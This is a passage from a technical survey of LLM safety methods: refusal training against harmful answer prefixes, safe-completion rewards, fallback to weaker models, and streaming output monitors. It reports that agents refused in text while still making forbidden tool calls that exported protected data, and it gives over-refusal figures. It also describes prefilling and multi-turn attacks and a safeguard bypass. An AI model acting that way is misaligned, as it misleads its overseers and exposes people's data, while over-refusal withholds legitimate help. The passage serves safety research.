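Qi and colleagues' remedy was to supply the missing examples. Each one consists of a harmful request $q$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary early refusal. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is abrupt: a first step of dangerous instructions breaks off and "I cannot fulfill your request" follows. The training loss is

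$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\Pr(r\mid q,h_{\le k})\bigr]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\Pr(y'\mid q')\bigr],$$

where $q'$ is a harmless request and $y'$ is the model's original answer to it. The second term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour in place. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests and set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

This training reduced harmful results for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first 5 tokens of the answer were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when the first 40 were. It also lowered the success rate of adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an attacker optimizes and appends to the request, from 36.5% to 18.4%, even though these attacks don't supply the answer's opening. Helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's answers beating those of an older reference model in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo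 much of the protection, raising the rate of harmful answers to 55.2%.

This is a form of recovery training. The prefix is the state, a harmful opening is a state that the normal policy should have avoided, and the examples teach the model what to do from there. Qi and colleagues note the connection, citing Recovery RL and control barrier functions, but leave it to future work. Their model acts as both the monitor and the recovery policy. However, it learns to refuse late, so the harmful opening stays in the answer and the user gets nothing useful after it. Backtracking solves the first problem by teaching the model to discard the harmful opening.

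The training also has a limited range. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues gave a Gemma-2-9B model trained this way 500 tokens of a harmful answer, five times the longest opening in Qi and colleagues' examples. The model refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the original model almost never refused. The deeper training therefore helped, but it did not teach the model to turn back from every point in an answer. The test counts only refusals within the next 50 tokens, and would miss a model that changed course without using a typical refusal phrase.

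### Whether newer models are still shallow

Several models from 2025 had the same weakness. In tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss refused less than 10% of the time after 25 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but its refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. Both models have since had successors, so these results don't settle whether current frontier models share this weakness.

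Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, tried to locate the tokens on which safety training was incomplete. They looked for "base-favored" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Harmful contexts had more of them than harmless ones, about 35 versus 25 at later positions. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count alone proves little, because probabilities sum to one, so any two models that differ must each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does.

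Bach and colleagues found stronger evidence with an intervention that lowered the score of each base-favored token in proportion to the difference between the two models' scores. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful results after a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The intervention requires running both models for every token, so they also built the penalty into training.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed only the order and staging of training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the safe one more probable relative to the unsafe one. For each pair, they checked whether the model's answer before training was closer to the safe or the unsafe answer, and counted the pair as easy if it was already close to the safe one. They trained from easy to hard pairs in three stages,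 and each stage used the model from the previous stage as its baseline.

They measured depth by the suppression of each token in an unsafe answer,

$$\delta_t=\log\Pr\nolimits_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})-\log\Pr\nolimits_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid q,y_{<t}).$$

At positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. With natural logarithms, this means a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely than before training with standard DPO, and about 8,100 times less likely with the curriculum. Standard DPO therefore also suppressed unsafe tokens at these later positions, probably because its training pairs contain complete unsafe answers. The curriculum caused almost no over-refusal. The main tests started from models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, in versions whose developers had removed the safety training. This makes the effect easy to measure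 but differs from how companies build their products.

The table shows how often a supplied opening led to harmful output with and without each method. The curriculum is compared with standard DPO. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) was designed mainly against hostile prompts, and its result is an average over five models.

| Method | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
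| Answers that begin badly (Qi and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Penalty on base-favored tokens (Bach and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Same | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Same | Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |
| Curriculum (Kumar and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* | Average of five | 49.6% | 21.7% |

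The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the requests and openings differ. Untreated Llama-2-7B-Chat had a rate of only 23.0% in Bach and colleagues' test, against 57.0% in Qi and colleagues' test. Every method helped, but none made the models reliable. Averages also hide failures. After fail-closed training, Llama3-8B still produced harmful output in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases. Strong suppression isn't enough because, as Kumar and colleagues' result shows, a model can make one harmful wording thousands of times less likely and still produce the same information in other words.

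### Writing the decision down

Ma and colleagues accept that the start of an output determines the rest, and have the model make an explicit decision there. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a line reading COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then its reply. Each training conversation is known in advance to be harmful or harmless. The model receives a reward of 1 if its decision in the last turn is correct and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise, so no second model has to judge the text.

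On five tests in which attackers spread a request over several turns, the average share of safe answers rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Much of this gain came from the line stating the model's decision. When the researchers removed that line but kept the assessment, safety fell on every test, and against human attackers it fell below the original model's. A program can also read the line directly, which solves the logging problem for refusals that a model writes itself.

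The defence also increased over-refusal. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, but on XSB, a test of exaggerated refusals, the refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. A system that refuses more than half of such requests would need a way to offer partial help instead. The attacks tested followed fixed scripts, and Ma and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem. Overwriting the decision could make replies either safer or less safe, so anyone who can write the start of the output still has a way to attack the model.

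### Agents that refuse in words and act anyway

An agent's refusal in text doesn't cancel a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often an agent's text and tool calls conflict. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine and finance, and asked them for protected data. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols but also called tools to query clinical data and export a document.

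The full experiment had 17,420 usable runs, including harmless control requests. Even when the system prompt required the models to check authorization before every call, they refused in text but still made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs on forbidden requests. All six models did this at least once. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in text (79.3%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7.2%.

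Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, after all tool calls had ended, so some of these agents may have looked at the data first and then declined to share it. That would be a late refusal, and less harmful than sending the data to someone. Claude also did better largely because it avoided tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. In runs with at least one call, each model stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. Avoiding tools keeps an agent safe in this test, but it also prevents the agent from doing much work.

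A developer who counts only refusals in the text would record many of these runs as successes. For the incident report, an agent could upload the file and then write that it cannot share personal data. Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the agents with a program that checked each call against written rules and blocked the forbidden ones. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the program, although the experiment could have missed a drop of less than about 10 percentage points. Under the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which personal data reached the final text fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

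## Giving partial help or a weaker model instead of a refusal

A system that decides how to respond before it answers can do more than comply or refuse. It can give only the safe part of an answer, refuse but suggest an alternative, or pass the request to a weaker model. How useful these options are depends on how much harm a wrong refusal does.

### Measuring what a refusal withholds

Researchers usually measure the over-refusal rate on a model's first reply, so it misses what happens if the user explains further. It also counts a bare "I can't help with that" the same as a refusal followed by useful advice. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the information that users needed was in the model's replies.

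They collected 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a student on a social media marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure online. For each request, they drew up a checklist of harmless facts that would serve the purpose, with 18 items on average, and a language model judged which items each answer covered. The score for a conversation is

$$U=\frac{\text{checklist items covered in at least one answer}}{\text{all checklist items}}.$$

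The first answers of 14 models covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the items. When the request included its purpose from the start, coverage rose to between about 25% and 72%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but withheld it because they misread the user's intent. This probably explains only part of the increase, because a stated purpose also makes clear which facts are relevant. For example, even a model that never refuses wouldn't explain brand voice to a student who asks only about impersonation.

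### Rewarding the safest useful answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as far as its content policy permits. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to either answer in full or refuse, based on the request. The researchers gave o3 two requests for the same electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began by asking how to light the charge.

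Safe-completion training judges the answer by whether it would make a harmful act materially easier. A general overview of how car thieves operate is acceptable, but working instructions are not. Intent matters only if the user states a wish to do harm, in which case the policy calls for a refusal even when the information is general.

The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a request and the written policy, reasons about the policy, and picks one of three responses: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, or a refusal with alternatives. A second model removes examples with unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.

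The second stage is reinforcement learning. One grader gives each answer a safety score $s$, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, with values in between for minor violations. Another gives a helpfulness score $h$ from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering something useful in its place. The reward is the product

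$$r=h\cdot s.$$

Suppose a user asks why two cleaning products are dangerous together and how much gas they produce. The graders might score four possible answers like this:

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete recipe with quantities | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explanation of the danger, with first aid | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

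The recipe gets no reward however helpful it is, and the bare refusal gets almost none. But the last row gets a higher reward than the fully policy-compliant answer above it. Because the reward is a product, extra helpfulness can offset a small violation, so training does not treat the policy as a hard limit. This may explain why, in a controlled comparison, the new method did slightly worse than refusal training on malicious requests about illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably minor.

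"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions: Toward Output-Centric Safety Training" compares GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5's answers were safe 9 percentage points more often on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and 10 points more often on malicious prompts. Because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training, the paper also compares two models that differ only in that respect. In this comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts but left it about the same on malicious ones, so the 10-point gain probably has other causes. Safe answers to malicious prompts became more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale.

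The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automated graders. On prompts about illegal behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the matched refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

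Safe completion changes what the model decides at the start of an answer, but it doesn't add a way to recover partway through. Graders are used only during training, when they read whole answers. In use, the model plans a limited answer before writing it, and the training adds no monitor to detect a dangerous detail that slips in later. If the request hides its danger well enough, the plan will be wrong.

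### Adding an alternative to a refusal

OpenAI's method requires retraining the model. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect by activation steering, which adds fixed vectors to a model's internal activations while it runs. This method keeps the refusal and changes what follows it.

The researchers compute two vectors at each layer. The refusal vector $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refuses, minus the average on harmful prompts that it answers. The alternative vector $v_{\text{alt}}$ is the difference in activations between refusals that include an explanation and a safe alternative, and refusals of one short sentence. They remove any component of $v_{\text{alt}}$ along $v_{\text{ref}}$, so that it captures only the constructive part.

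Before generation, the method measures how closely the prompt's activations align with the refusal vector, averaged over all layers. If the average is zero or negative, it leaves the model alone. Otherwise, at token $i$ of at most $T$, it changes the activation $h_i$ to

$$h_i'=h_i+\lambda_{\text{ref}}\Bigl(1-\sqrt{i/T}\Bigr)v_{\text{ref}}+\lambda_{\text{alt}}\Bigl(1+\sqrt{i/T}\Bigr)v_{\text{alt}},$$

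where $\lambda_{\text{ref}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{alt}}$ are the initial strengths. A quarter of the way to the maximum length, the push toward refusal has halved and the push toward alternatives has grown by half. The steering acts throughout the answer, but on a fixed schedule that ignores what the model has written. Like safe completion, it therefore depends on a decision made before the first token.

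In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Kwon and colleagues got more refusals that offered safe alternatives while preserving performance on harmless tasks. The gate also separated harmful prompts from school mathematics more consistently than two earlier methods, one of which intervened on many mathematics questions. However, the gate detects whether the model is inclined to refuse, not whether the request is harmful, so it would miss a disguised request that doesn't trigger that inclination.

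Longer refusals also create more opportunities to reveal something harmful. Kwon and colleagues therefore measure leakage, which is how often an answer that offers an alternative also contains unsafe content. If 80% of answers offered an alternative and 5% of those leaked, 76% of all answers would contain a safe alternative and 4% an unsafe one, but a count of alternatives would include both.

### When the user explains the request

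A user who is wrongly refused can explain why they asked. To test whether this works, Zheng and colleagues simulated 5,970 conversations. In some, the user explained that their purpose was harmless. In the rest, the user only objected, rephrased the question or made small talk. The table gives results for five of the models. A conversation counts as harmful if any answer in it scores 4 or higher on a five-point harmfulness scale.

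| Model | Items covered: first answer | Purpose stated at once | After clarification | Harmful: first answer | After clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

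With clarification, 13 of the 14 models covered more of the checklist than when they had the purpose from the start. This is partly because a conversation contained four answers on average and could cover an item in any of them. But extra turns without clarification raised coverage by only 5 to 20 percentage points, compared with 24 to 51 points with clarification.

Users who explained their purpose got more complete answers than those who objected or rephrased the request. Answers that followed a justification covered 16.4 points more of the checklist than the model's average, while those that followed an objection or a rephrased request covered 7.1 points less. Justification also increased harmfulness less than half as much as asking the question again with the harmless purpose built in.

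The rise in harmful answers is a serious problem, and its size varies widely among models. The simulated users were all harmless, but someone lying could give the same explanations and get the same answers. A plausible story was enough to get a harmful answer from Qwen3-Next-80B in most conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that a model can become much more helpful with only a small increase in harmful answers. Conversations that began with a firm refusal ended about as harmful, on average, as those that began with partial or nearly full help, so refusing at first offered little lasting protection.

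### Passing the request to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a weaker model answer some requests. Classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competitor. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

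An average over all sessions is a poor guide for people working in the affected fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Handing tasks to Opus 4.8 therefore preserved much of the performance on them, though they may have been easier or harder than the rest.

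False alarms then increased for a time. Amazon researchers found a prompt that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. It returned on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

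Customers complained about the safeguards, and Anthropic has since narrowed them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, fell by about 60% per session with the next version. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allows the new version to search for vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing, and life sciences research and development still went to Opus models. Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards in both cybersecurity and the life sciences. Organizations can apply to use the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5.2, for beneficial work in these fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

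According to Anthropic's help pages, the classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1 and can also respond to harmful output. Opus 5 has similar checks, which cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a handover to another model. For example, an agent sending an incident report to an auditor could change models partway through because the report describes malware.

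When a handover interrupts a streamed answer, the weaker model continues from the text without receiving the first model's reasoning. The application should drop any unfinished call to one of its own tools. Anthropic also routes later requests in the same conversation to the weaker model for about an hour, so one false alarm can affect many answers.

### What a weaker model makes safer

The fallback model, Opus 4.8, resembles the backup controller in the Simplex architecture, but nobody has proved that it keeps a conversation inside a safe set. It is safer because it is less capable and so gives a malicious user less help.

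If anyone can already use the weaker model directly, switching a request to it gives an attacker nothing new. The system is then about as safe for that request as if the stronger model did not exist, provided the classifier triggers the switch before the stronger model has written anything useful to the attacker.

The weaker model must be less capable in the field the request concerns. From August 2026, Anthropic sent Fable 5's biology requests to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Fable 5's cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, which also handles risky cybersecurity requests made to Opus 5. A single fallback for all subjects would have to be weak in every dangerous field and would give worse answers than necessary in most of them.

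Switching to a weaker model doesn't prevent harm that the weaker model can also cause. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon technique, every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the bypass had exposed no special ability of Fable 5. Sending the same request to Opus 4.8 therefore wouldn't prevent the demonstration unless that model refused. Similarly, a much older model can explain how to make toxic gas from the cleaning products.

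When a weaker model takes over during streaming, it inherits the text that triggered the alarm and may continue from it. The stronger model may also have already supplied the difficult part of the answer. Discarding the partial answer, as Anthropic's system does when it isn't streaming, avoids the first problem, and also the second if nobody has seen the text.

Handing an agent's task to a weaker model lowers the risk of deliberate misuse but may raise the risk of mistakes in ordinary work. If the handover comes halfway through a database migration, for example, the new model must finish the job with less skill and without the first model's reasoning.

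### Hidden safeguards and the case for a plain refusal

Fable 5 also launched with safeguards that users could not see, for requests that might help develop competing AI models. Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective in these cases by altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or fine-tuning a small part of the model, rather than handing over to another model (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

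A hidden safeguard gives attackers less feedback for probing its limits. But users can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, and may rely on it. Nobody outside the company can count how many harmless requests trigger the safeguard, and researchers measuring the model's ability can't tell which results to trust.

Anthropic has since made the restriction visible. Its developer documentation now lists the development of competing models as a refusal category, alongside cybersecurity and biology, and states that harmless machine learning work can trigger this refusal. A handover between models is also visible, because the response names the model that wrote it and marks where one model took over from another.

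For the same reasons, plain refusals have some advantages over partial help. A refusal shows that the system has withheld something, whereas a partial answer can look complete. A safety leaflet that silently omits one dangerous combination may be worse than no leaflet, because readers will assume the list is complete. A safe completion avoids this problem only if it states what it has left out.

Refusals are also predictable. A developer can write a program that recognizes a refusal code and responds in a fixed way, but no simple code shows how much of an answer is missing. Refusals are also easier to contest, because the user knows there is something to explain. In Zheng and colleagues' test, conversations that began with a complete refusal gained the most from clarification, although they also had the most to gain. A refusal that states its reason is even easier to contest, because the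 user knows which suspicion to address.

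## Monitoring the output while it is being generated

Before the first token, a system can choose wrongly between a refusal, partial help and a weaker model, and the mistake may not be evident from the prompt. A streaming monitor checks the answer while the model writes it, so it has more evidence with every token. The software that serves the model sends each new piece of text to the monitor and shows it to the user either immediately or after the check, and this choice matters as much as the monitor's accuracy.

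### What a monitor reads

The simplest monitor is a separate classifier that takes the text of the request and the prefix as input. It works with any model, including one that a developer pays to use through an API, but it repeats much of the generator's computation. A linear probe avoids this by computing a weighted sum of the generator's own activations and comparing it with a threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. Retraining the main model's final layer as a detector worked even better, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the main model's size. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

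A monitor can also use the model's own assessment of its answer. The software interrupts generation, prompts the model to judge or refuse what it has written, and reads the result.

Designers often combine these. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a lightweight classifier that screens every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more computation. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. If the second classifier uses 20 times as much computation per exchange and checks 5% of exchanges, the pair uses a tenth of the computation needed to run the second on everything. But the second classifier never receives the exchanges the first one misses, so the first must be sensitive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with separate classifiers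 and reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with Anthropic's baseline classifier for whole exchanges. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, so it can't have wrongly refused more than that share.

### Checking tokens, sentences or whole answers

A monitor can check an answer after every token, after every sentence, or once at the end. For a 500-token answer with 25 tokens per sentence, that means 500 checks, 20 checks or one. Checking every token allows the earliest alarm, but most checks then happen mid-sentence, without the rest of the sentence as context. In an example from *FreoStream*, a guardrail blocks the words "how to overdose" in a passage about preventing overdoses. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guardrail that checks every token, reduces such errors by raising an alarm only after two unsafe verdicts in a row. A single check at the end has the full context, but by then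 the user has either waited for the whole answer or already read it.

*SentGuard* checks the output at the end of each sentence. The software holds new tokens in a buffer until a sentence is complete. The guardrail then checks the request and everything written so far, while the generator works on the next sentence. If the guardrail finds the text safe, the buffer releases the sentence. The user waits for the first sentence to be generated and checked. After that, text arrives at the generator's normal pace, provided that each check takes less time than generating a sentence.

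The researchers trained the guardrail on 62,000 complete and partial conversations. They cut the partial ones off at the ends of sentences, usually near the first unsafe sentence if the answer was unsafe. Each conversation is labeled safe, uncertain or unsafe, and an operator can decide whether "uncertain" triggers an intervention or only further monitoring.

Training on partial answers seems to matter a great deal. On complete answers, SentGuard's average F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms, was 88.7, almost the same as the 88.5 of Qwen3Guard-8B, a guardrail twice its size. On partial answers the gap was wide. These are results on WildGuardTest, one of five test sets:

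| Guardrail | Caught within 1 sentence | Within 2 | Within 6 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, for complete text | 64.1% | 71.5% | 79.6% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, for single tokens | 33.8% | 52.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 23.4% | 39.4% | 72.6% | 16.3% |

The guardrails in the table also differ in their training data, so the table doesn't prove that sentences are the best unit. The test counts sentences from the start of the answer, so an alarm that comes before any harmful text still counts as a catch. The false alarm rate depends heavily on the material. On Safe-RLHF, another of the five sets, SentGuard raised alarms on 15.2% of safe answers.

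### Keeping up with the generator

Whether a user sees a dangerous token depends on the latency ratio $\rho=r/\bar g$, the monitor's time per decision divided by the generator's time per token. In the earlier case, the monitor takes 5 milliseconds per decision and the generator takes 20 milliseconds per token, so the ratio is 0.25. Suppose that token 50 completes a dangerous instruction. That token is ready at 1,000 milliseconds, its verdict arrives at 1,005, and token 51 follows at 1,020. If the software shows each token only after its verdict, the user receives all the text 5 milliseconds late and never sees token 50. If the rule requires two unsafe verdicts in a row, the software must hold token 50 until 1,025 milliseconds, a delay no reader would notice.

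Now suppose the monitor needs 30 milliseconds, a ratio of 1.5. It falls another 10 milliseconds behind with every token, and its verdict on token 50 arrives at 1,520 milliseconds. If the software waits for each verdict, the answer takes about half as long again. If it doesn't wait, the user sees the dangerous token half a second before the alarm, along with about 25 more tokens. In general, the verdict on token $n$ comes after the token by

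$$d_n=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } \rho\le 1,\\ \bar g+n\,(r-\bar g) & \text{if } \rho>1.\end{cases}$$

Below 1, the delay is constant and small. Above 1, it grows with the length of the answer.

Checking less often gives the monitor more time for each check. With one check every $m$ tokens, the relevant ratio is $r/(m\bar g)$. A monitor that takes 150 milliseconds has a ratio of 7.5 if it checks every token, but only 0.3 if it checks every 25-token sentence. However, the user then waits 650 milliseconds for the first words, because generating the sentence takes 500 milliseconds and checking it takes 150.

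### Harm already written and harm to come

A fast monitor is of little use if it detects harmful content only after the model has generated it. Many streaming guardrails learn boundary detection, finding the first token at which the answer is already unsafe. A forecasting guardrail instead estimates how harmful the answer is likely to become if the model continues. *Predict, Don't React* gives the example of the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet. A boundary detector may therefore pass it, but a forecaster should give it a high score.

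A forecaster needs training examples that pair a prefix with its future risk. The researchers had four open models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, each write four continuations of a prefix. A guardrail for complete text then scored the 16 resulting answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The training target is the average,

$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} O\bigl(q,\;y_{\le t},\;\tilde y^{(m)}\bigr),$$

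where $q$ is the request, $y_{\le t}$ the prefix, $\tilde y^{(m)}$ a continuation and $O$ the score. If 12 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target if most of its continuations are harmless, even when it came from an answer that turned out to be unsafe. For the last token, the target is simply the label of the complete answer.

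The resulting guardrail, StreamGuard, learns to predict these targets from the request and the prefix, so it doesn't need to generate continuations when deployed. Training doesn't require anyone to mark the exact token where each answer becomes unsafe. However, the targets depend on which models generate the continuations. If those models often return to safe text, the average will understate the danger from a model that doesn't.

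The researchers tested whether alarms came on time, using 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked an unsafe sentence. An alarm was on time if it came by the end of that sentence. They measured false alarms separately, on harmless answers from XSTest, a test whose prompts contain words that sound dangerous.

| Guardrail | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
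| StreamGuard, 1 billion | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

Forecasting therefore brought a modest gain over boundary detection. The small version was about as timely as the large one, which helps keep the latency ratio low. But in 91% of the answers, the marked sentence was the first one, so the test gives little evidence about danger that emerges late in an answer, where forecasting ought to help most. An alarm can also count as on time when it follows the dangerous words within the marked sentence, so the software still needs a buffer. Because all 813 answers are unsafe, false alarms are impossible, and StreamGuard's F1 of 97.5 on this test only restates the share of answers caught.

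FreoStream reduces false alarms by predicting how an answer will continue. A small guardrail model checks every token. If it flags the answer, a second copy of the guardrail with extra trained weights summarizes how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the text so far together with that summary, and classifies the answer again. The system blocks the answer only if both checks classify it as unsafe. In one case, the first check flagged an answer that described a hypothetical fraud scenario for teaching, but the second identified the educational purpose and let the answer continue.

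With GPT-4o as the generator, this step reduced over-refusal from 28.7% to 7.2% on average over four tests, while the attack success rate rose only slightly, from 12.0% to 12.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, over-refusal fell from 20.9% to 9.4%. The second check can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch harm that the first check passes. To catch more of it, the researchers also retrained the first check, using only the part of the training signal from the reasoning examples that pointed in the same direction as the signal for detecting unsafe tokens. This lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 17.1% to 12.5%.

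The second check runs while the generator keeps writing, and *FreoStream* reports a total running time close to that of the original guardrail. It doesn't report how often the final verdict comes before the user sees unsafe text. The second check can write up to 1,024 tokens. If it writes 200 tokens at 5 milliseconds each, the verdict takes 1 second, and a generator that needs 20 milliseconds per token writes 50 more tokens in that time. The software can hold these tokens back until the verdict arrives, in which case the user notices a pause only at suspicious passages.

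### Prompting the model to judge its own unfinished answer

A model that doesn't stop a harmful answer by itself may still refuse if the software makes it start a new turn. Safety training teaches the model to begin its refusals right after the assistant header, the marker that opens each of its turns. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, inserts this marker partway through an answer, and the model then often refuses to continue.

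The method has a written version and a probe version. In the written version, the software copies the state of the generation at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It inserts the marker into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues. The probe version also inserts the marker, but instead of having the model write, it reads the model's activations there and applies the simple classifier from the researchers' comparison of harmful and harmless conversations.

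The main test gave Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows the range over four sets of requests, and how often each check flagged harmless prompts from XSTest and from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Check | Harmful answers stopped | False alarms, XSTest | False alarms, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | – | – |
| Marker, written refusal | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
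| Marker, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |

The probe's false alarm rate was at most 1.8% on each of seven ordinary benchmarks. Its detection rate stayed near 100% on all the open models tested, even after 2,500 harmful tokens. The written version depends more on the model's safety training. It got Claude Sonnet 4 to refuse again more than 95% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, but did much worse on a DeepSeek model. The probe still worked on that model, so the model's activations distinguished harmful text even when the model didn't refuse to write it.

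The probe also still detected over 99% of harmful answers at a depth of 100 tokens after 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction fine-tuning. By comparison, 50 such steps lowered the refusal rate at that depth from 90% to 10% in a Gemma model trained to refuse after a harmful opening, as Qi and colleagues proposed.

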